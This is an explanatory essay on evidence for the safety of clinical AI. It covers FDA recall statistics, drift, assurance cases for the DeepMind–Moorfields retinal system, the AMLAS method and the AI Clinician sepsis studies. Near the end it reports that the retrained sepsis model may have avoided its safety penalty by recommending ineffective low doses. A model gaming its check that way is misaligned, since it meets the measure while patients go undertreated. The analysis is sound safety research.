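Case studies tend to cover spectacular failures, so they can't show how common failures are. The obvious source for that is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices and publishes recalls and adverse event reports.

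*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors. In 79 cases, the recall came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly earlier cut-off and counted 43 recalled devices out of 903 (4.8%).

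Both studies asked whether devices with better evidence were recalled less often. In the raw figures from Ren and colleagues, the difference is large:

| Clinical performance study before authorisation | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for more characteristics, most of the difference disappeared. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around both figures was far wider than the gap between them. These records are therefore weak evidence that validation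 prevents recalls, although it may well do so.

The recall figures are even weaker evidence about AI. Devices that combine software with hardware made up 29 of the 43 recalls, and 12.1% of such devices were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some of those recalls probably had nothing to do with an AI model. Among recalled devices, Ren and colleagues most often found problems with how people used the device (12 devices), followed by problems with the software (11) and the output (10). These counts overlap because a device can have more than one kind of problem. Still, a test on stored cases does not cover problems of use.

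Adverse event reports come closer to measuring harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% described disruption to care and 4% described near misses. That is about 43 reports of harm, but nobody knows how many times the devices were used. A million uses would mean one reported harm per 23,000 uses, and 100 million would mean one per 2.3 million. If hospitals report only one harm in ten, the true rate is ten times higher in either case.

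There are good reasons to suspect heavy under-reporting. When a model misses a cancer, the patient has a missed cancer, which also happens without AI, and the doctor may have no reason to blame the software. Reports also rarely separate the model's contribution from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user. Among the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 826 had no matching entry in either the American database of adverse events or the European safety notices they searched, yet 22 of those 826 were recalled. In other words, about half of all the recalled devices had left no trace in the places where one would look for early warnings. (The researchers matched records by the names of products and manufacturers, so they may have missed some.)

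Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes, in discussing Epic's sepsis model, that nobody has to report centrally when faulty AI of this kind leaves a patient without appropriate care. A hospital therefore learns almost nothing about such a product's safety from finding no recalls or incident reports for it.

### Drift after installation

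A model can also become less reliable after a hospital has tested it properly, because patients, treatments and recording habits change. This is called drift, and it undermines the premise that conditions will stay much as they were during the test.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2025 study in which a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally lost positive predictive value over time and produced more false positives. They also cite a study of models that predict acute kidney injury, in which drift varied from case to case and updating the model could improve its performance. Dutta and colleagues checked the new sepsis model week by week for five and a half months and found no drift, so drift isn't inevitable, at least over short periods.

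Repeating the original test regularly is an obvious remedy that works in a silent trial, but it is harder once staff act on the alerts, because the model then influences the labels used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 label depends on, so that a doubtful alert is recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their results, though they found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new model was switched on. The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. If an alert leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and a useful alert counts as a false alarm.

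Users' responses to a system also change over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts the more often the alerts were repeated, and in which doctors responded less to a computer's prompts over a series of colonoscopies. Recalculating the AUC every month would not reveal these changes.

Vendors' updates cause more abrupt changes. In one 2026 analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 44.9% of the radiology AI devices had received new software versions. The records often don't link incidents to versions, so it can be hard to tell which version harmed a patient or whether a later one fixed the fault.

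### From an output to a harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe five stages by which such problems reach patients. First, a weakness arises upstream, for example in the choice of what to predict. Second, it shows up in the AI's behaviour, perhaps as a missed case. Third, staff accept, question, delay or ignore the output. Fourth, their response changes a decision or puts pressure on the service, for instance by lengthening a waiting list. Fifth, a patient may be harmed. Events can skip stages or stop at any of them. They propose a check at each stage, with a named person responsible and a limit agreed beforehand that triggers action.

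Their paper is an argued perspective based on studies chosen to illustrate the route, and nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. It is useful mainly as a guard against counting every wrong output as an injury or assuming that a correct output is safe. A screening model that correctly finds more disease can still make care worse if the extra referrals overload specialists and urgent patients wait longer.

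The best example of the first mistake comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model for advice. Reviewers examined 1,469 encounters and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes. If a recommendation that reached the notes counts as uncaught, the clinicians failed to stop 58% of the harmful advice, compared with 17% of the unsafe doses in the simulated intensive care ward. In 118 encounters (8.0%), however, the reviewers judged that the system had fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events related to the system. A reviewer who looked only at the outputs would probably have banned the system, but the trial doesn't support a ban. Nor does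 it support recommending the system everywhere, as a reviewer who looked only at the risks it removed would have done, because it doesn't rule out harms that are rare or take longer than two weeks to appear.

The Kenyan notes also show why the medical record deserves attention, since a mistake in a note can mislead every clinician who reads it later. The risk is greater with digital scribes, which are software that listens to the consultation and writes the note. Coiera and Liu (2022), in *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reported that speech recognition could make more errors than human typists, and that less than a fifth of a conversation between doctor and patient might belong in the record. A scribe therefore has to leave out much of the conversation, and may omit an important symptom. Language models have since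 made scribes far more capable, so those error rates are out of date. Sebin and Karaman Sebin write that researchers still need to monitor how documentation errors spread through records.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that researchers have demonstrated many hazards of clinical AI but know much less about how often those hazards injure patients. Incident reports have no denominators, experiments often use invented cases, and audits of past data usually stop at the model's output or the doctor's decision. They cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which 1,048 used real patient data and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. An August 2026 paper on devices on the American market is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Even trials may not help much, because trials of medical AI seldom report harms, as Coiera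 and Liu point out.

Because of this gap, hospitals can't show that most of their AI is safe, and critics can't show that it has injured many people.

### Bad metrics or a limit of metrics?

A defender of metrics can argue that these cases show poor testing. The Michigan researchers revealed the first sepsis model's poor performance by calculating its AUC, without using a safety case. This argument is stronger for some cases than for others.

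| Case | Premise that failed | Would better validation before use have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| First Epic sepsis model | Labels; timing of the test | Yes |
| Retinal screening in India | Representative test cases | Yes, with photographs from the clinics' own cameras |
| Retinal screening in Thailand | Tested workflow | Partly: the rejected photographs, but not the connections or referrals |
| Cost algorithm | Labels | Only if someone had questioned the target |
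| Veterans' risk model | Stable conditions | No, but repeated testing can detect it |

The reply is right about the sepsis model and the Indian clinics. Epic's second version is good evidence for this, because better labels and local training raised the AUC at every site that compared the two versions. A hospital that had run a silent trial of the first version, using only scores from before doctors acted, would have learned what it needed to know within months.

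This defence of metrics is less convincing for the Thai clinics. The share of rejected photographs, the upload time and the distance to the nearest specialist are arguably metrics, but they describe the clinic rather than the model. Evaluators would think to measure them only after working out how a patient gets from the camera to treatment, which is hazard analysis rather than validation.

Obermeyer and colleagues proved through measurement that the cost algorithm was biased. Testing it against the developer's chosen target would not have revealed this, because the mistake was in choosing that target. A safety case would at least have required someone to write down the claim that cost is a fair measure of need, and a doctor or a patient might then have challenged it.

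A safety case might have prevented the harm, but none of the published accounts describes one for any of these systems, so there is no evidence that it would have. Epic's developers could have written a safety case claiming that billing codes identify sepsis accurately, cited their own validation as evidence and been satisfied. The claim would then have been visible, but a hospital would still have needed someone with the knowledge and authority to say it was wrong.

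## Building a safety argument for a retinal diagnosis system

In 2018, Google's AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published a system that reads eye scans about as well as the hospital's best specialists. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system and its tests. Safety engineers at the University of York then used the published results to work out what a hospital would need to know before relying on the system's reported performance.

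### The system and its score

Moorfields scans patients' retinas using optical coherence tomography (OCT), which builds a three-dimensional picture from reflected near-infrared light. Experts read the scans to decide how soon each patient needs to be seen. The most urgent finding is choroidal neovascularization, new blood vessels growing under the retina that can quickly and permanently damage sight.

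The system consists of two neural networks. The segmentation network labels every point in the scan as one of 15 types, such as a healthy layer, a pocket of fluid or a gap caused by a blink. To train it, ophthalmologists labelled a few slices from each of 877 scans. The classification network receives only the labelled map, not the scan, and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. The developers trained it on 14,884 scans. They trained five copies of each network and averaged the answers from all 25 pairings.

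Researchers tested the system on 997 patients who were not in its training data. Graders determined the correct referral for each patient from the full medical record, including what happened later. Eight Moorfields experts, four retina specialists and four optometrists, judged the same patients twice, first from the scan alone, which was all the system had, and then with a retinal photograph and clinical notes as well.

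The system chose the wrong referral for 55 patients (5.5%). When eight experts worked from the scans alone, the best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, too close to the system's rate to show a clear difference, and the other six did significantly worse. When the experts also had the photograph and notes, five did about as well as the system and three still did worse.

De Fauw and colleagues also tried to measure harm. They gave each kind of wrong referral penalty points based roughly on how many weeks of treatment an urgent patient would lose, with a maximum of 100 for an urgent patient whom nobody would call back. The system's average penalty was lower than any expert's, and it never recommended observation only for any of the 252 urgent patients. The rule of three therefore puts the true rate of that error below about 1.2%, which is reassuring but still compatible with one urgent patient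 in 84 being sent home.

The system did much worse on scans from a different manufacturer's machine. It got 46.6% of referrals wrong in a test on 116 patients, because the segmentation network mistook the sharper image for extra layers of retina. The developers retrained that network with 152 scans from the new machine and left the classification network unchanged. The system then made four errors in 116 (3.4%), which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 9%. In a trial with a third make of scanner, it got 16.4% of 61 scans wrong before retraining and 9.8% afterwards, though the retraining used only six scans.

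### The argument behind the score

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning*, stated the argument that the DeepMind paper had left implicit. The argument is very short, and its claim that the system performs at least as well as experts rests directly on the test results. A companion paper by Picardi and Habli (2019), *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, sets out the argument in the diagram notation GSN, with one part for each network.

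Picardi and colleagues judged that an assessor would need to know more about the clinical setting, the benchmark, the choice of model, the training data, the test data and the development process. Each raises awkward questions about the Moorfields system, and the DeepMind paper and its supplement answer some of them.

Picardi and Habli limit the claim to Moorfields' own referral pathway because all the scans came from the hospital's 32 sites in and around London. The test patients had already come to an eye hospital with disturbed vision, and a quarter of them needed urgent referral. A high street optician sees far more healthy people, so the same system would raise more false alarms there for every urgent case it found. The four referral categories are also Moorfields' own, and another hospital might define its categories differently.

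Whether the system is as good as experts depends on which experts it is compared with. These eight all worked at Moorfields and had between 2.5 and 21 years' experience. De Fauw and colleagues list their posts but do not explain how they chose the experts. Including less experienced optometrists makes the system's ranking look better, but optometrists staff this kind of clinic in the NHS, so leaving them out would have been odd too. Even with all the information, all eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of patients. Expert performance therefore varies widely, and Picardi and Habli leave open whether matching it is good enough.

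The choice of two networks needs a justification other than accuracy, because a single network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%. The two-network design has the advantages that a new scanner requires retraining only the segmentation network and that clinicians can look at the labelled map. Picardi and Habli mark the second advantage as undeveloped in their diagram, since it was unclear how well clinicians would accept the display. They also point out that the map shows which tissue the system found, but not why that led to a particular referral. It was wise to leave this claim open, since the doctors in the simulated intensive care ward got little help from explanations.

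An assessor would ask where the training labels came from. They appear in one of the DeepMind paper's tables as "gold standard" referral decisions, but according to the methods section, they came from an automated search of patients' notes, with clinicians reviewing the scans. This is less thorough than the full review of records used for the test labels. Random mistakes in the training labels are not a major concern, because if they did much damage, the system would do badly on the test. A disease that Moorfields' staff routinely overlooked would be more serious, because it could be missing from both the training and test labels.

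One question about the development process is whether the developers kept their data properly separated. They tuned the networks on a validation set of 993 scans. The published tables list 7,621 patients for training and 927 for validation, a sum of 8,548, but the total stated in the paper is 7,981. Either the researchers counted some patients twice or some patients had scans in both sets. The 997 test patients were separate, so neither explanation affects the 5.5% figure. But tuning a model on patients whose scans were also used to train it can lead developers to choose the wrong version, so an assessor would want to know which explanation is right.

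### Separate arguments for confidence

The pattern that Picardi and colleagues propose keeps the performance claim and the test results, and adds five assurance claim points. An assurance claim point is a mark on a link in a GSN diagram, showing that a separate argument, called a confidence argument, justifies relying on that link. For example, the main argument might include the claim that the system matched the experts on a certain set of patients, and the confidence argument would give the reasons why those patients are a good enough test. This keeps the main argument short, but someone who reads only the main diagram still sees little more than a claim and a score.

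Here is how the branch on test data might look for the Moorfields system, using the facts that De Fauw and colleagues published:

- Main claim: At Moorfields, the system recommends referrals at least as well as experts do.
- Context: The test set of 997 patients. (The assurance claim point is on the link from the main claim to this item.)
- Confidence claim: The test set is good enough to support the main claim.

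The table breaks the confidence claim into sub-claims, each with its own evidence. The last column lists the defeaters.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The patients resemble those the system would triage | All came to Moorfields with disturbed vision, and the test used their referral scans | The scans date from 2012 to 2017 |
| The set covers the conditions that matter | 252 urgent, 230 semi-urgent, 266 routine and 249 observation-only patients | The researchers excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases |
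| The reference answers are right | Junior and senior graders, none of them among the eight experts, reviewed full records with follow-up | A disease that nobody recognised would count as absent |
| The scans are of ordinary quality | The researchers removed only three test cases for lack of signal and kept other poor scans | A clinic must notice and retake unusable scans |
| The set is large enough | 997 patients, against a calculated minimum of 553 | The minimum concerns overall sensitivity and specificity, not rare errors |

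The second row is the weakest. Patients with the excluded conditions will still come to the clinic, and the system will still recommend something for them. A developer could collect more cases, or narrow the claim and have a person read the scans of anyone who might have a rare condition. Neither remedy is likely to change the AUC for urgent referral, which was already 0.992.

The confidence argument produced no new measurements. All this evidence was already in the paper and its supplement, where a careful statistician could have found it without a diagram. But a writer can mention an exclusion in half a sentence of a methods section, whereas a confidence argument requires the writer to defend the claim that the set covers the conditions that matter.

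The York argument also has a weak step. Picardi and Habli support their claim that the segmentation network produces device-independent maps with two AUCs, 0.992 for the original scanner and 0.999 for the second one. These figures measure how well the two networks together identify urgent referrals. They suggest that the maps are good enough for that purpose, but they don't measure the accuracy of the maps themselves. "Device-independent" also overstates what the network can do, since it needed retraining before it could handle a new scanner. The diagram links the claim to its evidence, so a reader can easily spot the mismatch, but only by checking the original paper.

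Picardi and Habli acknowledge the larger limit that their assurance case "does not directly address patient safety". It covers how well the model performs, but not whether the clinic sees urgent patients in time, whether staff would notice a wrong recommendation, or what they would do if the software stopped working. It gives better reasons to trust the estimate of the error rate, *e*, in the earlier formula for expected harm, but does not help estimate *u* or *s*.

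### Starting from the hazards

The York researchers later developed the pattern into a full method. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues presented a set of reusable patterns in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, and Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version of the method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The main change is that the argument in AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system and works towards a score that the model must reach.

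Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages. The right-hand column below is an invented example of how a developer might apply them to the retinal system.

| Stage | What the developer does | Retinal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Takes the safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis and decides which apply to the model | The hazard is that an urgent patient waits too long, so the model must recognise 99% of urgent patients |
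| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | 99% sensitivity on every scanner in use, including for patients with a second eye disease |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Scans from each scanner, with a minimum number for each cause of urgent referral |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, chooses one and logs the reasons | A record of why two networks are better than one |
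| 5. Verification | Has the model tested on data that its developers have not used | A separate team gathers blurred scans and early disease |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in its real setting and monitors whether the assumptions still hold | The software rejects scans from an unfamiliar scanner |

Each stage has its own argument pattern, a template with blanks for the details of the system. The completed patterns together make up the safety case for the model. Developers are expected to return to earlier stages, for example to collect more data after a failed verification test.

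Even the hypothetical 99% requirement would change how much testing is enough. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test about 300 urgent patients without a miss to support it. The Moorfields test set had 252, so it would be too small even if the system had recognised every one of them. The 5.5% error rate alone does not show this shortfall.

The data for stage 5 also differ from an ordinary test set. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, and want the people gathering them to try to make the model fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate will be higher than the rate in ordinary use. A hospital therefore also needs an ordinary sample of its own patients to estimate how often the model will be wrong.

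Stage 6 deals most directly with the scanner problem. A clinic that replaced its machine without telling the developer could have had nearly half its patients wrongly referred. When De Fauw and colleagues ran the original system on the new scanner, its five segmentation networks produced strongly different maps of the same eye. They suggest using such disagreement for automatic quality control. A hospital could require the software to withhold its recommendation when the maps differ too much, but someone would first have to test how many wrong referrals this would catch and how many correct ones it would delay.

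Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 is the hardest part. Paterson and colleagues use a road sign detector for a driverless car as their worked example. Their analysis of the vehicle leads to three requirements: the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then replace all three with a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. With a combined score, as with accuracy, fewer false alarms could offset missed signs. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer must show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, and they list the precise definition of safety metrics among the method's open questions. AMLAS requires developers to connect the score to the hazard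 but gives no general method for doing so. They would have to produce something like Pai's calculation for the taxiing aircraft.

A hazard analysis can also miss things. Paterson and colleagues report that a team applied AMLAS to an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified, in which the system correctly classified a case as positive but marked too little of the tissue. A standard confusion matrix would count this as a success. The discovery sent the team back to its original hazard analysis, as the method requires. Both sides can claim the example, since the metric hid the problem but it took experience with the system, not the designers' analysis, to reveal it. (Researchers have also applied AMLAS to an AI that recommends sepsis treatment, which the next section describes.)

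### What two companies made of it

In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined whether AMLAS, which was not written specifically for medicine, would suit health care. Researchers from York and NHS Digital, which ran national IT services for the English health service, held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned hospital care, so that its staff can coach them. For the review, the companies compared each AMLAS stage with what they already did, but neither used AMLAS to build a safety case.

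Both companies judged safety mostly by performance metrics. The mammogram company found it "difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety", though it added that the safety of the wider system depends on more than metrics. The other company required an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases for extreme events such as death. Neither had explicitly derived the model's requirements from the hazards of the whole system.

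No test could confirm the second company's target of zero misses, and the review gives no link between the company's AUC target of 0.80 and an acceptable amount of harm. Working down from the hazards might lead to a less strict target for misses, or to a second check by a nurse.

The companies accepted the six stages in principle and thought they could follow them, but objected that engineers might see safety work as a distraction from building models and that spare data for independent verification are hard to get. One conclusion from the workshops was that software should fill in most of the logs. Laher and colleagues also found that AMLAS needed to specify where clinicians should take part, how to check for unfair results between groups of patients, and what the hospital must do once the software is installed.

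This is weak evidence that the method works. Only two companies took part, and the paper's authors included employees of both and one of AMLAS's developers. The companies could show that the method seemed sensible to people who might use it, but not that it would uncover a hazard or make a product safer. Their account of their own practice is more valuable, because it suggests that the short argument from test score to safety also appeared outside academic papers.

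NHS Digital later published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) to fill the gaps. It recommends involving clinicians in describing the care pathway, setting the safety requirements, judging the data and testing the installed system. It warns that a high score may be weak evidence of performance on rare conditions if the data contain few examples, which is the doubt about the conditions excluded at Moorfields. It also warns that a hospital's past records may be biased even if the model will be used in that same hospital.

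The guidance also covers what happens after the sale. The developer should set a requirement for data drift at stage 2 and meet it at stage 6. The manufacturer and the hospital should agree on who monitors the model's performance and who manages changes to it. If a manufacturer says it can do all this without the hospital, the guidance advises asking for clear evidence. For the retinal system, such an agreement might simply require the clinic to tell the developer before buying a new scanner.

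### Adding the rest of the system

AMLAS covers a single model. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places AMLAS within a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's freedom to decide for themselves. An integrated argument connects the technical claims to their clinical and social setting, and a grounded one ties them to established safety practice, beginning with hazards.

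The structure has four parts:

- The ethics argument explains which trade-offs the developers made and why the people affected, or their representatives, should accept them.
- The system safety argument covers hazards in the wider system and the means of controlling them, such as backups, monitoring and human oversight.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model, such as the retinal system, uses the AMLAS patterns.
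- The argument for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, uses evidence from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

The penalty points at Moorfields show why a technical score may need an ethics argument. De Fauw and colleagues treated an unnecessary referral as less harmful to an individual than a missed disease. That is reasonable for the patient being scanned, but an unnecessary urgent appointment can delay another patient's, and the points do not count that delay. Somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable, and the ethics argument would record who decided and why. The system safety argument would have to show that the clinic has enough appointments to keep the delay within that limit.

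Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and their larger structure does not provide it. The structure does help to show where evidence about one kind of model cannot replace evidence about another. If Moorfields added a language model that turned each recommendation into a letter to the patient, the hospital would probably know little about the model's training data, so it could not complete the AMLAS argument about that data. The developer's tests might show that the model seldom invents facts, but the hospital would need to know that it will not change "urgent" to "routine". A simple safeguard would be to have ordinary software print the urgency and the appointment date, and let the language model write only the rest.

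## Turning clinical hazards into tests in two intensive care studies

The safety argument for the Moorfields system covered only the model's performance. In each of two studies published in 2022, researchers first identified how an intensive care patient could come to harm, then used those hazards to test a model. One model recommends treatment for sepsis, and the other predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, safety engineers at York, worked on both studies. Both models learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a teaching hospital in Boston.

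### A model that learned to treat sepsis

The AI Clinician, whose advice the simulated ward at Imperial College imitated, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), built it with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the most reward. They split the records of 17,083 admissions into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 patient states, using 48 variables such as heart rate and blood test results. In each state the model chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It gains 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 100 if the patient has died. The software uses how past patients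 moved between states after each action to calculate which action leads to the highest expected total.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that a reward 90 days away does not train the model to keep blood pressure up in the next hour, which is what these drugs are for. When they rebuilt the system, it left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for much of a 15-hour period. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival. They added that the critics had used different patients and a different model, and had shown only one case. The last point is fair, but the reply did not establish how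 often the original AI Clinician would do the same thing.

### What the policy value measures

Researchers usually summarise such a model by its policy value, the average number of points it would earn if doctors followed all its advice. Nobody had treated patients that way, so the developers estimated the value from records of what doctors did. Their method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

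*w* = product over all time steps of (probability that the model would choose the action taken) / (probability that doctors would choose it)

The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' rewards. A record gets a large weight if the doctors did what the model would have recommended, and almost none if they did not. Few records match at every step, because a record has about 14 four-hour steps. If doctors agreed with the model half the time, independently at each step, about one record in 16,000 would match throughout.

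In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, tried four versions of this method on sepsis records and judged such methods unreliable for the purpose. Their own models also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the models' estimates favored an option doctors had rarely tried.

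Jeter and colleagues noticed a related oddity in the AI Clinician's published results, where a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the developers built. Komorowski and colleagues explained that this policy's score comes only from patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score does not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. That shows the model has not simply learned to withhold treatment, but the patients who count most toward its score could still be healthier than average.

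Other researchers have described how the value can be misleadingly high or low. According to *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a policy of withholding treatment from every critically ill patient could get a very high value because doctors almost never do this and the deaths would drop out of the average. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that doctors who have more information about a patient than the model has are likely to get better results despite a lower value.

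### Four dangerous situations

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician without relying on policy value. Following the AMLAS method, they used expert opinion and the literature to describe four situations in which a dose would probably be much too low or much too high. They then counted how often doctors and the model chose such a dose.

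In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure. CVP is central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor level (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
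| C | MAP and CVP both low (at most 55 and 5) | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid level (over 240 mL an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Untreated low blood pressure can lead to organ failure and death, and excessive pressure can lead to bleeding or a stroke. Too much fluid can also damage organs. Scenario A covers the hazard that Jeter and colleagues had illustrated with one patient, and tests for it at 29,089 points in the records.

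Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that met one of the four descriptions. They found the size of the penalty by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the model's behaviour. These penalties are short-term signals of the kind that the earlier critics had found missing. The results cover 984,269 decision points:

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decisions | Estimated policy value |
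|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

(The doctors' figures for the four scenarios add up to 1,000 more than the reported total of 21,489. Decisions that fall under both A and C can explain at most 356 of the difference.)

The two models' policy values are on different scales, because only the retrained model loses 30 points for each unsafe decision. If it made one such decision for every three patients, its average would fall by ten points even if just as many patients survived. Festor and colleagues expected its value to be lower for this reason. A buyer who compared only policy values would therefore choose the original model, which made more unsafe decisions. To find out whether more patients would die with the retrained model, one would have to score both models with the original reward,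 and the estimate would still have the weaknesses that Gottesman and colleagues described.

The values also imply implausible death rates. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion in which the value is proportional to 100 − 200*m*, where *m* is the share of patients who die. If the 2022 study kept the original scale, the doctors' value of 0 would mean that half their patients died, and the original model's value of 99.5 would mean that at most one in 400 would die. About a fifth of the patients actually died.

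The count of unsafe decisions is easier to interpret, and the improvement was modest. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 unsafe decisions, or about 6%. Festor and colleagues call the result a "safe" policy, but it still made nearly 19,000 decisions that they had defined as unsafe. A few lines of ordinary software could block all of them, because each scenario depends only on recorded measurements and the recommended dose. A penalty is more flexible, since the model can still recommend a penalized dose when the records suggest that following the usual rule would lead to more deaths. The value of that flexibility depends on how often the rule is wrong.

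The retrained model may also have learned an easy way to avoid the penalty. It recommended more low-dose vasopressor, which Festor and colleagues think may be a correction for untreated low blood pressure. But scenario A counts a decision as safe if it includes any vasopressor, even if the dose is too low to help. In scenarios B and D, only the highest of the five levels counts as unsafe, so moving down one level also avoids the penalty.

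### Why doctors failed the test

In scenario A, experienced staff made decisions defined as unsafe more than half the time. They may have neglected thousands of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, or the definition may have included many reasonable decisions. Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the doctors' unsafe decisions, so the meaning of the totals depends largely on which explanation is right.

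Festor and colleagues found that doctors' unsafe decisions in scenario A were associated with less organ failure, no sedation and low lactate, a blood measure that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors may therefore have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, but acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained. In scenario B, some patients may have needed high blood pressure because of a brain injury. Other decisions there look more like mistakes, since very sick patients may have stayed on a high dose after they no longer needed it.

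Much of what a doctor notices is missing from the database. Habli and colleagues had already pointed out that hospitals cannot electronically record some of the fluid a patient loses, so the AI Clinician might recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much. A doctor might also ignore a wildly abnormal blood result that a model would treat as accurate.

This affects the comparison between doctors and the model. If most of the doctors' decisions in scenario A were justified, a model that treats more of those patients is recommending unnecessary drugs, and its count of unsafe decisions is lower partly because these mistakes are counted as safe. Clinicians could settle much of the question by reading the full notes for a few hundred of the doctors' decisions and judging how many were errors.

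The thresholds are also open to challenge, because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison of doctors with the original model across a range of cut-offs. The model made fewer unsafe decisions than doctors in A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. The result therefore does not depend on choosing 55 rather than, say, 60. But no cut-off can show whether staff neglected a patient or had good reason not to intervene.

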